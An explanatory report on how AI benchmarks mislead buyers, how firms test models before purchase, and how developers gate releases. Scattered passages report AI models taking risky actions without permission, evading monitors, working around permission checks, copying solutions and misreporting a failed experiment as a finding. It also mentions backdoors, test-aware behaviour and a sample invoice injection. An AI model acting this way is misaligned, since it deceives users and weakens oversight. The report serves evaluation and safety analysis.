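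This shows that the models had seen some of the answers, but not how much this exposure raised their scores. GPT-5.2's results are more informative. It solved 31 problems that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required an "edit_only" setting that the problem description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's chain of thought identified roughly which version of the software had introduced it. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, far more than the gap between the leading models, although GPT-5.2 may have solved some of them without having seen the answers.

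Companies train on different data, so some models may have seen more of the answers than others, which could make the ranking wrong. A buyer can't check which answers each model has seen. OpenAI stopped publishing its scores on the benchmark in February 2026, less than three weeks after Opus 4.6 came out. Anthropic has had similar doubts about other tests, and suspects that leaks may have inflated the 99.8% that Opus 4.6 scored on a mathematics competition for high school students.

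### Broken tasks

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after an audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken.

Some of the broken tasks reject correct work because their hidden tests require details that aren't in the instructions. Others have instructions that point the model towards the wrong behaviour, or tests so lax that an incomplete fix passes. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one in its original software, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of all the tasks in the benchmark. In a separate review, five software engineers checked each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark.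 Neither review covered the tasks that the filter passed, so there may be more broken ones.

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3% by then. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least ten of those 80 points came from broken ones. Lax tests probably account for part of this, and copying may account for more. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

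SWE-bench Verified has the same fault, although experts had checked it before its release. OpenAI reviewed 138 problems that its o3 model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model can solve those without inside knowledge, the highest honest score is about 84%, and models that score around 80% are already within a few points of it.

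Other benchmarks may be no better. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI published ratings of one benchmark as verified and three as flawed (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It couldn't find enough information to judge another four.

### The Llama 4 model that ranked second

LMArena, which runs the Chatbot Arena site, ranks models by visitors' votes rather than by their performance on a fixed set of tasks. Visitors enter any request they like, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one.

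In April 2025, Meta's new Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on the LMArena leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. But Meta had entered an "experimental" version tuned for conversation, which wrote longer answers with more formatting and a lot of emojis. When LMArena added the version Meta had released, it ranked 32nd, Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reported.

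Meta broke no explicit rule. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena didn't specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had included "experimental" in the model's name. LMArena replied that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and it tightened its policy. The Decoder reported that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

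A developer can get a similar advantage by entering many versions in private and releasing the one that scores best, without customising anything for voters. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 private Meta models on Chatbot Arena in the month before Llama 4 came out. To see how much luck was involved, they entered one of their own models twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them.

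LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that these scores were within each other's margins of error, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, and it matters to a buyer because a difference of four places can be due to noise alone.

The two sides disagree much more about how many points a developer can gain from private entries. The margins of error in the experiment were about 20 points either way, or a standard error of about 10. With that much noise, the highest-scoring of ten identical models would score about 15 points too high on average, and the highest-scoring of 27 about 20. LMArena puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 entries and 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. Singh and colleagues estimate a far larger gain from a simulation, but they report it as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place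 and about 50 points from 20 in another. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model with a 100-point lead wins 64% of its comparisons and one with an 11-point lead wins 52%.

LMArena mainly objects that the simulation's result depends on how much the versions differ in quality, and that the researchers chose this number arbitrarily. The objection seems right, so the figure of 100 points is weak evidence. But real versions do differ, and collecting new votes corrects only for luck in the earlier score. A version chosen because visitors really do prefer it will keep its high score. LMArena considers this feedback that helps developers find their best model. The score is less useful to a buyer whose staff have different preferences, such as an insurer whose claims staff want short answers without emojis.

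Both sides have a commercial interest in the dispute. The researchers acknowledge that most of them work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. LMArena did promise that if a developer tests more than ten versions in parallel, it will label the released model's score "provisional" until that model has collected 2,000 new votes.

### A perfect score in one setup and 70% in another

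In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. ARC Prize, the foundation that created the test, verified the result, but the run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize's figures in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). A buyer who saw only the 100% and 79% scores would pick OpenAI's model, even though Anthropic's scored higher when both used the standard setup.

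An adapted setup can be fair. In the similar case of GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version that scored 99.9% with an adapter, the software company MindStudio argued that if products such as ChatGPT normally let a model keep its reasoning from one step to the next, a test that does the same arguably reflects real use. The problem was that OpenAI's launch chart compared this result with those of older models tested under less favourable conditions. A business that connects the model to its own software should check whether that software also preserves the reasoning. If it doesn't, the standard result is probably the better guide.

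### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has tried to measure something closer to what an employer wants to know. It gives models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. People grade the results against a rubric, a list of things an employee's work would have to get right. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely leave the task to the model.

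*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six recent models met this standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. Yet the two models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

This may be partly because an overall index hides what a model is good at. In the previous generation, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Epoch's October newsletter gave Fable 5.1 a score of 166 rather than 164, so a two-point lead on the index also means little.

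Benchmarks also tend to leave out work that is hard to grade, as *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) points out in its account of an earlier round. The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at those that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as an important discovery. A benchmark that checked only whether the code ran might have given it full marks. The leading models averaged 65% in that round, but Hong and colleagues stress that this doesn't put them 65% of the way to automating the work, because they may have met the easier items on the rubric and missed the harder ones. A human employee who handed in any of that work would have had to revise it or start again.

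The study's main weakness is its small size. The October round had only 11 tasks. If the November round also had 11, and the gap between the two models varied across tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the average gap would be about six points. A 17-point gap would then be hard to attribute to chance. With a standard deviation of 30, the standard error would be about nine points, and chance would remain a plausible explanation.

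The selection of tasks also makes the models look worse than they are. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and staff now partly automate that step. If tasks are removed once models can do them, the remaining tasks will always show models failing. The rubric also reflects what one small research group expects of its staff, which may have little in common with what a hospital or a law firm expects.

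*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used a different set of 206 professional tasks, from fields such as chip design, law, finance and biology, and ranked another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, first but found it bad at software engineering. Both studies may be right about their own tasks, but an employer whose work resembles neither set can't tell from them which model to buy.

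### Ability scores and safety

Most benchmarks count the tasks a model finishes without measuring how it finished them. Anthropic reports in its system card for Opus 4.6 that the model scored 72.7% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a computer, up from 66.3% for its predecessor. It also reports that the model sometimes took risky actions without the user's permission when operating a computer, and that it had become better at carrying out suspicious side tasks without alerting automated monitors. Neither finding lowered its benchmark scores. An office assistant that deleted a colleague's files to make room for a report would get the same score as one that asked first, as long as both finished the report.

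A high score on a hacking test can be a warning, since it doesn't show whether the model's safeguards would stop a criminal from using that ability. To judge safety, a buyer needs the parts of the system card that describe the model's behaviour and safeguards.

### What scores are good for

Scores are still an easy way to draw up a shortlist. On a benchmark with 500 sound tasks, a buyer could reasonably keep every model within about five points of the leader and drop the rest, except any that are much cheaper or known to be good at the buyer's kind of work. Using several benchmarks that resemble the job helps, as does reading the notes on effort settings and number of attempts, because a model may lead only at a setting the buyer can't afford. The time a model takes also matters. On the computer-use test OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per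 task in simulations, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

Scores are also fairly good at showing trends, because most of the faults can't account for a large enough change. The best result on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even if models had failed every broken task at the start and passed every one at the end, that would explain only about 30 of the 57 points. Copied answers could explain some of the rest, but probably not all.

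Comparisons between models are most reliable when one organisation runs them all under the same conditions. Anthropic did this for part of Terminal-Bench, where it ran Gemini 3 Pro on the same type of computer and with the same scaffold as Opus 4.6. Gemini scored 56.2%, about nine points below Opus. A difference in scaffolds therefore can't explain the gap, though Anthropic was testing a rival's model against its own. The benchmark also has only 89 tasks, which gives each score a standard error of about five points, so confirming even a nine-point lead would require a task-by-task comparison.

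## How businesses choose models, and how to test one before buying

Large companies increasingly use public rankings to shortlist models, then try those models themselves. These trials vary a lot in quality. Many firms have no written standard for a good answer, and a small trial can miss serious errors that would occur hundreds of times a month in normal use.

### From public rankings to in-house trials

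In May 2025, the venture capital firm a16z surveyed 100 chief information officers (the executives in charge of a company's computer systems) in 15 industries. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* that buyers increasingly used external benchmarks such as LMArena, the leaderboard based on visitors' votes, as a first filter. They compare this to companies' use of the Magic Quadrant, the research firm Gartner's chart ranking software suppliers. Buyers then turned to their own benchmarks, sets of cases with agreed answers, and their developers' opinions. One executive said it was hard to choose "without really trialing things and getting employee feedback".

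a16z had a financial interest in the first half of that finding. Thirteen days before the survey came out, Midha (2025), in *Investing in LMArena*, announced that the firm was a founding investor in LMArena's seed round. Midha hoped that "Arena-tested" would become a seal of quality. The survey article's passage on benchmarks names LMArena but not the investment. a16z has also invested in OpenAI, which had the largest market share in the survey. The second half of the finding, that buyers still have to test for themselves, does little for LMArena and is easier to trust for that reason.

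The executives answered about a month after Meta's Llama 4 showed how LMArena's ranking could mislead a buyer. The version that earned the high rank was not the one Meta released. A trial would probably have exposed the problem, because a company could only have tried the released version.

Buyers also told a16z that security and cost had become more important relative to accuracy and reliability. "For most tasks, all the models perform well enough now," one said. That may be true of drafting emails, but a company can't know whether it is true of its own work without testing the models on that work.

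### How much testing companies do

Surveys from 2026 suggest that many companies test loosely. Deccan Chronicle's *57% of Enterprises Deploy GenAI, but Just 15% Have Purpose-Built AI Testing* (2026) reports a study by QualiZeal and HFS Research of 101 American quality and technology executives. In the study, 57% of companies used generative AI in their regular business, but only 15% had a testing approach designed for AI. Among companies that ran AI in production, 37% had no specific department or team responsible for its quality. QualiZeal sells software testing, so it benefits if companies believe they test too little.

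*AlphaEval* (2026) includes a survey of 27 companies that make AI products. Seven had no explicit criteria for evaluating their product, and 19 left testing to developers as a side task. Seventeen had little confidence that a new model version improved the product.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) examined how companies test AI agents, which carry out work in several steps. Three quarters of the teams in its case studies had no set of test cases with expected answers. They relied on user feedback, monitoring, and trials with some of their users. In a separate survey, only 39% of respondents compared their agent with the software or people it would replace, and 26% said that no meaningful comparison existed. One company's agent, for instance, took over personnel work that people and older software had done together. A company that skips the comparison may know how often its agent is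 right without knowing whether its staff did better.

VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) reports that half of the 157 companies surveyed had released an agent that passed their internal tests and then failed a customer. When asked for their main testing tool, 17% named tools supplied by model developers and another 17% had no dedicated tool. The respondents chose to take part, so these shares may not hold for companies in general.

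Such figures can be unstable. In VentureBeat's next survey, 56% of companies with autonomous agents let them make some changes to live systems based on automated tests alone, or planned to within a year, down from 75% a month earlier (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). Companies may have become more cautious, but the drop could also come from a different mix of respondents.

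All these figures describe how companies organise their testing. They don't show how many companies tested a particular model before they bought it.

### Hospitals and the sepsis model

The effects of relying on a supplier's figures are easier to see in hospitals, where researchers have checked such figures against the records of hundreds of thousands of patients.

About 65% of American hospitals used predictive models in 2023, according to an American Hospital Association survey that Nong and colleagues analyzed in *Health Affairs* in 2025. These models estimate such things as a patient's risk of getting worse. Of the hospitals using them, 61% had checked their models for accuracy and 44% for bias, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health. Better-funded hospitals that had built their own models were more likely to run the checks. Nong and colleagues want more hospitals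 to test models on their own data, MedTech Dive reported. Checking was more common in the 2024 survey, in which 71% of hospitals using predictive models had checked all or most of them for accuracy, and 57% for bias.

Some of the hospitals that didn't check were using a model that performed much worse than its developer reported. Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, offered hospitals a model that predicts sepsis, a reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so random guessing would score 0.5.

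In 2021, Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays and measured an AUC of 0.63. The model raised an alert for almost one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis during the rest of their stay.

Epic's arithmetic was correct. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained why their results differed from Epic's in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had counted a case as sepsis if the hospital billed it as sepsis, and had dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model could therefore score well by spotting sepsis only when the doctors did. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and excluded warnings that came after a clinician had stepped in. Hospitals want warnings about patients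 whose sepsis their doctors haven't yet recognised, and Epic's score didn't measure how well the model provided them.

Later studies broadly agree with the Michigan result. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of the sepsis model, with more than 900,000 patients, and found an average score of 0.65. In one of those studies, the score ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. Two other Epic tools scored below the range Epic had reported. But Epic's model for spotting patients who are getting worse scored 0.79, almost the same as the 0.80 Epic reported, so a supplier's figure can also be accurate.

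Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in November 2022. It learns from each hospital's past patients and uses a clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 visits at four health systems. The new version outperformed the old one at all four and scored between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's own tests.

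Even so, each hospital had to find its own settings. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to raise an alert at a risk score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could wait until 37. With Emory's setting, Michigan would have missed more than 40% of its cases. Between 74% and 87% of the patients who set off an alert didn't have sepsis. The results also exclude the 10% to 30% of cases in which patients developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was ready.

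An Epic spokesperson pointed out in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that most of the studies Patel and colleagues combined had tested older models, and that Epic advises customers to test locally. But Wong and colleagues report that more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study.

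The sepsis model is a far simpler program than a language model, so its error rates don't apply to Claude or GPT, but hospitals are adopting language models quickly. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of American hospitals used generative AI in 2025. Most of them used it to write notes from recordings of appointments, and 34% of all hospitals used AI to write discharge summaries. These uses are harder to check than a sepsis score, which a hospital can compare with what happened to the patient later. Somebody who knows medicine has to read a discharge summary against the patient's chart.

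### An acceptance test, step by step

Suppose the insurer from the first section handles 50,000 claims a month and wants an assistant that reads a claim, looks up the policy and drafts a recommendation for the claims staff. The insurer's figures here are invented. A law firm or a hospital would follow much the same steps.

The insurer begins by writing down what the assistant has to do and which mistakes would be severe. Severe mistakes might include recommending that a valid claim be rejected and leaking one customer's medical details to another. A wrong date in a summary would be minor unless the date decides whether the policy had lapsed. Graders will need an example of each kind, or they will rate the same mistake differently.

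Next, the insurer draws its test cases at random from claims that it closed in the past three months. The supplier can't have trained the model on these claims, because they are private and recent, and the random draw makes the result apply to an ordinary month. The files should contain only what the assistant would see in real use. If they include a claims handler's closing notes, the model can copy the answer, much as the first sepsis model got credit for warnings about patients whom doctors were already treating. Experienced staff should also decide the right answers afresh, because using the original decisions would give the assistant credit for repeating handlers' mistakes.

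The engineers who write the assistant's instructions need a set of insurance claims to practise on, separate from the set used for the final test. If they adjust the instructions after reading the failures on the final set, the score will rise partly because the instructions now fit those particular claims. The insurer then needs a new set for the final test.

The insurer should set its pass marks before the first run. Anthropic surveyed its staff about Opus 4.6 without doing this, and had to decide what the answers meant after seeing them. The insurer might require 90% correct answers, no severe errors and a limit on the cost per claim. It should also give some of the cases to its own staff, because a new assistant that matches them at half the cost may be worth having even if only 88% of its answers are correct.

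Graders shouldn't know whose work they are reading, so the insurer can put the drafts from the two models and its own staff into the same format, remove the names and shuffle them. The manager who negotiated the deal with the supplier is a poor choice of grader. Two people should independently grade some of the same cases. If they disagree about one draft in ten, a difference of two points between the models means very little.

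The insurer has to test the whole assistant, with the scaffold, tools and permissions it will have in use. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the software company Box, says the scaffold now affects results more than the choice among the leading models does (Marshall, 2026, *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*). Box therefore tests models and scaffolds in combination. The insurer can run its assistant on a copy of the claims database and check which records it opened or changed, as well as what it wrote. This may reveal permissions the assistant doesn't need. Without access to the payment system, for example, it can't send money to the wrong person. It is also worth running each case several times, since a model may handle a claim correctly in one run and get it wrong in the next.

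Then some of the testers play dishonest customers. One might hide an instruction in the small print of a repair invoice telling the model to approve the claim, and another might ask for a neighbour's medical records. As with other misuse, a single trick that works matters more than the share of attacks that fail. The testers should also check whether the supplier's filters block honest work. For example, a life insurer has to process claims involving poisonings and overdoses, which a filter might block as dangerous requests.

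If the assistant passes, the insurer can start with a small group. Forrester, a research firm, recommends recruiting volunteer users to try an agent before everyone gets it. The insurer could give the assistant to one office for a month, let the staff there make all the decisions, and keep the old process running everywhere else. It should decide in advance what would make it return to the old process, such as two severe errors in a week. University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* reports a survey of 2,527 people by Sinch, a supplier of customer messaging, in which 74% said their company had withdrawn or shut down an agent that dealt with customers. Some of those withdrawals may reflect good monitoring more than bad testing. Greg Carlucci, an analyst at Gartner, said a company will find things to adjust only once customers are using the agent.

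The last step is to repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model. In VentureBeat's October 2026 survey, 47% of respondents said their company had replaced the model in a working application during the past year. Marshall reports that the change took at least a few weeks of extra engineering at 70% of those companies, and more than a month at 36%. In 45% of cases, the company either had to rework the application because the new model did worse, or went back to the old model. An executive had already given a16z one reason why switching takes work: "all the prompts have been tuned for OpenAI".

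A higher total score can hide new errors. Suppose the old model got 184 of 200 cases right. The new one gets 12 of the 16 failures right but fails ten cases that the old one handled, so the score rises to 186. But the staff have learned where the old model needed checking, and they will trust the new one on the ten kinds of claim it now gets wrong. The insurer should compare the two models case by case. It should also ask for a version of the model that will not change, if the supplier offers one, and rerun some of the cases every month in case something changes without notice, as happened to ChatGPT users in April 2025.

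### A score of 184 out of 200

Suppose the assistant gets 184 of 200 claims right and makes no severe errors. Its score of 92% beats the 90% pass mark. But with only 200 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 87% to 95%, so the assistant's long-run accuracy could well be below 90%. It would have needed 189 correct answers to put the whole interval above 90%. The insurer should decide before the test whether the pass mark applies to the score or to the bottom of the interval, because afterwards everyone will know which choice lets the assistant pass.

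All 16 failures were minor. At that rate, the assistant would make 4,000 minor errors a month. If staff notice every error and need five minutes to correct each one, they will spend about 333 hours a month on corrections, roughly the working time of two people.

Severe errors are the bigger worry, although the test found none. By the 3/n rule, finding none in 200 cases is compatible with a rate of up to 1.5%, or 750 severe errors a month. The true rate may be zero, but if it were 0.5%, or 250 a month, a test of 200 cases would still find none 37% of the time.

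The insurer can then reduce the number of severe errors it might be accepting in several ways. In the table, grading a test case takes ten minutes and reviewing a draft in daily use takes two.

| Choice | Severe errors a month could still reach | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the result as it is | 750 | None |
| Test 3,000 random claims, with no severe error | 50 | 500 hours, once |
| Test 200 claims from the riskiest 5%, with no severe error | 38, if severe errors occur only there | 33 hours, once |
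| Have staff review every draft and catch 80% of severe errors | 150 | About 1,670 hours a month |
| Use the assistant only for 5,000 simple claims a month | 250 | The staff handle the other 45,000 claims as before |

A larger random test gives the most dependable answer but takes one grader about three months. It may also reveal severe errors. If the true rate is 0.5%, the insurer should expect about 15 in 3,000 claims. The test would still be worthwhile, because the insurer would know what goes wrong and could try to fix it.

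Testing only the riskiest claims takes much less work. The insurer might believe that severe errors happen only in the 2,500 claims a month where the policy has an unusual exclusion. A clean result on 200 of those claims limits severe errors to 1.5% of the 2,500, or 38 a month. This works only if the belief is right, and the first test can't confirm it. A clean result on the about 190 ordinary claims in that test is by itself compatible with 750 severe errors a month among all 47,500 ordinary claims. The belief has to come from people who know the claims well.

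Reviewing every draft would take more than ten full-time employees, which might cancel out whatever the assistant saves. The assumption that reviewers catch 80% of severe errors is also optimistic. Even in the worst case, only one draft in 67 would contain a severe error, and people tend to read less carefully after many drafts with nothing wrong. The insurer can measure the share of errors reviewers catch by adding known errors to some of the drafts.

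Limiting the assistant to simple claims helps less than it seems to, because fewer of the test results apply. If only 60 of the 200 clean results were for simple claims, the severe error rate for those claims could be as high as 5%, or 250 errors in 5,000 claims a month. Simple claims are probably safer than this calculation suggests, but the insurer would need another 140 clean results for them to lower the limit to 1.5%, or 75 errors a month. The insurer could also have the assistant only summarise the file and let a person decide the claim, which would make some of the assistant's severe errors minor.

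Combining testing with staff review probably makes the most sense here. If the insurer tests 200 of the risky claims without a severe error, and staff then review every draft for that group, the limit falls from 38 to about eight a month. The review takes 83 hours a month, or half of one person's time. The insurer can reduce the remaining doubt about the ordinary claims by checking a few hundred of them at random every month after the launch.

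The insurer should also compare these numbers with its current record. If its staff already make severe errors in 1% of claims, or 500 a month, a test of 200 cases is too small to show whether an assistant that makes at most 750 is better or worse than they are.

### What no customer can test

The insurer can't find out whether a criminal could use the same model to make a weapon or break into a hospital's computers. It has no biologists or hackers on its staff, no access to a helpful-only version of the model, and no good reason to try. A thousand other companies running equally careful acceptance tests wouldn't find out either, because each would test the model on its own ordinary business.

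Acceptance tests also can't detect hidden behaviour such as a backdoor, because the customer can't guess the input that triggers it or look for it inside the model without the weights. They do have an advantage over a laboratory's tests, because a real claim that arrives through the insurer's own software probably looks much less like a test than an invented scenario does. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test is therefore less likely to hide its usual behaviour. But acceptance tests won't reveal misbehaviour that occurs only when the model has a chance to, say, copy itself or disable its monitoring, because processing claims never provides that chance.

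Customers also cannot see how the model behaves in the developer's internal deployment, where Anthropic's staff found it working around permission checks. An assistant could get all 200 claims right while the same model was misbehaving at the company that built it. On all three matters, the insurer depends on the developer's system card and on whatever external evaluators had the time and permission to find out.

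## How a company decides whether a model is ready to release

Customers have to trust the developer's decision to release the model when it comes to these dangers. Developers make that decision at a release gate. The gate matters most when the model is late, a rival has just launched and most of the company wants to start selling.

### How a gate works, and how pressure gets round it

For a release check to work, the company must write down before testing begins which tests the model will take, which version will take them, and which results would stop the release. Anthropic had no such plan for its staff survey on Opus 4.6. Even with a written plan, a team under pressure can keep testing until it gets the result it wants. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing a test by luck. If the team tests three checkpoints and submits only the best result, the chance of a pass rises to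 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. The plan can't ban retesting, which is legitimate after a genuine fix, but it can require the team to report every attempt.

One named person should make the decision and accept the remaining risk in writing. When a committee decides by consensus, each member can assume that somebody else checked the biology results. The decision-maker has to be senior enough to stop a launch, and people that senior are usually responsible for revenue too. A chief executive who has told investors to expect a new model in the spring will feel pressure to release it then, even if the sales department doesn't push for it.

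A board committee with the power to delay a release is a partial remedy. OpenAI has one, the Safety and Security Committee. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign for stronger nonprofit control of OpenAI, reports that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that it had twice formally requested that models be delayed, and at other times had asked for more data before its final review. This is some of the best evidence that an internal committee can delay a release, because Kolter gave it in court rather than in a launch announcement.

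The people who review the evidence shouldn't answer to the product team, and their pay shouldn't depend on the launch date. Even if reviewers have this independence, a company can weaken them by giving them the results late, as GPT-4o's testers feared would happen to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. It can also overrule them. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the advisory group recommends safeguards and OpenAI's leaders approve or reject the recommendation. Someone has to make the final decision, but leaders face few consequences for overruling the reviewers if nobody outside the company hears about it.

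If testing starts late, the launch date should move by the same number of days. In the earlier example of a launch planned for 29 March, a ten-day overrun in training would move the launch to 8 April and leave the four weeks of testing intact. Moving the date is harder once a company has announced it, promised the model to customers or, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, sent out invitations to the launch party. A company can also keep the date by labelling the release as preliminary. Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental" while giving it to all its free users, so a gate should count a model as released on the day the public can use it.

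The last part is a written record with the original test plan, any tests the team dropped, the reviewers' advice, the objections and the reasons for the decision. Such a record would have let an outsider determine whether OpenAI shortened the testing of GPT-5.2. Staff can keep their doubts out of the record by raising them only in conversation. A company's lawyers may prefer that, since plaintiffs can ask for the record after an accident, and California is already suing OpenAI over an incident in July.

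### The rules at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The table compares three companies' safety frameworks: OpenAI's from April 2025, Google DeepMind's from September 2025 except where the table gives another date, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy from February 2026. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison published on the forum LessWrong in 2025, describes who decides at each company.

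| Company | When it must test | Who decides | What permits an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Before releasing a frontier model, and before internal use of some powerful agents | Its leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee | A rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards |
| Anthropic | Before releasing a much more capable model, with a broader risk report every three to six months | The chief executive and a responsible scaling officer, with high-risk cases going to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects board members | The policy no longer contains a binding pause, so Anthropic needs no exception from one |
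| Google DeepMind | At regular intervals, with a fuller review before release if a model reaches a critical level of ability | Internal councils, such as the AGI Safety Council | In the February 2025 version, Google's adoption of the measures may depend on what other developers do |

None of the three gives an outsider a vote on whether to release a model. OpenAI's rules are the most explicit about what happens at each level of danger. If a model reaches the "High" threshold, OpenAI may not deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If it reaches "Critical", OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

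*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where accidents kill people. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises its oversight. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the companies had quantified the risk they would tolerate, stated the level of model ability at which they would pause development, or looked systematically for unknown risks.

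METR had found that commitments to halt development were common in such frameworks. The two findings are compatible. A company can promise to stop if a model becomes too dangerous for its safeguards without stating how dangerous that is, which makes the promise difficult to break and difficult to rely on.

The scores rate written frameworks, and a company with a vague framework may still test carefully. Some of the study's researchers had earlier proposed their own system in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), so the study partly measured companies against a standard that the researchers favoured. This objection applies less to the gap between 35% and 52%, since a company could close it with measures that another developer had already adopted.

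### Rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI added its exception for rivals in April 2025. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical abilities but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's. OpenAI reasons that a rival's unprotected model raises the danger for everyone, so strict safeguards on its own model prevent less of it. A criminal who can get help from the rival's model gains little by breaking through OpenAI's filters.

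That is a reasonable argument about one criminal, but it gets weaker when many are involved. Suppose the rival's model helps 1,000 criminals a year, and an unprotected model from OpenAI would help another 50 who couldn't have used the first one. The company could decide that a 5% increase is not meaningful, although 50 more people would have committed crimes with its help. Requiring OpenAI to keep stronger safeguards than the rival also demands little if the rival has almost none. OpenAI would be making the decision just after a competitor's launch, when it would have the most to gain from concluding that the conditions were met. The public announcement is probably the strongest protection because it would let others check that conclusion.

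Anthropic's policy used to contain a similar exception. In February 2026 the company went further and removed its commitment to pause training if it could not guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. In place of the commitment, it promised regular risk reports and a public safety roadmap. Under the new policy, Anthropic would delay development if its leaders believed that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers stopped and others didn't, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

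Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told TIME that the change was understandable but a bad sign about how well society was prepared. Painter also worried that without a fixed threshold, danger could grow gradually without a single moment that set off an alarm. Gan's model of the race gives Anthropic some support, since one developer's restraint achieves something in the model but much less than a common rule. Anthropic's new condition also has a practical problem. Leading developers are often so close that each can believe it is not in the lead, and then none of them would have to wait.

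Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that by staying in the race and competing on safety, the company can improve practices across the industry, for instance when new recruits tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that this happens but considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate", and points out that a company could set the same example from second place.

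### The times companies held back in 2026

Developers voluntarily delayed valuable models several times in 2026, so commercial pressure does not always prevail. Pretraining, listed in the last row of the table, is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.
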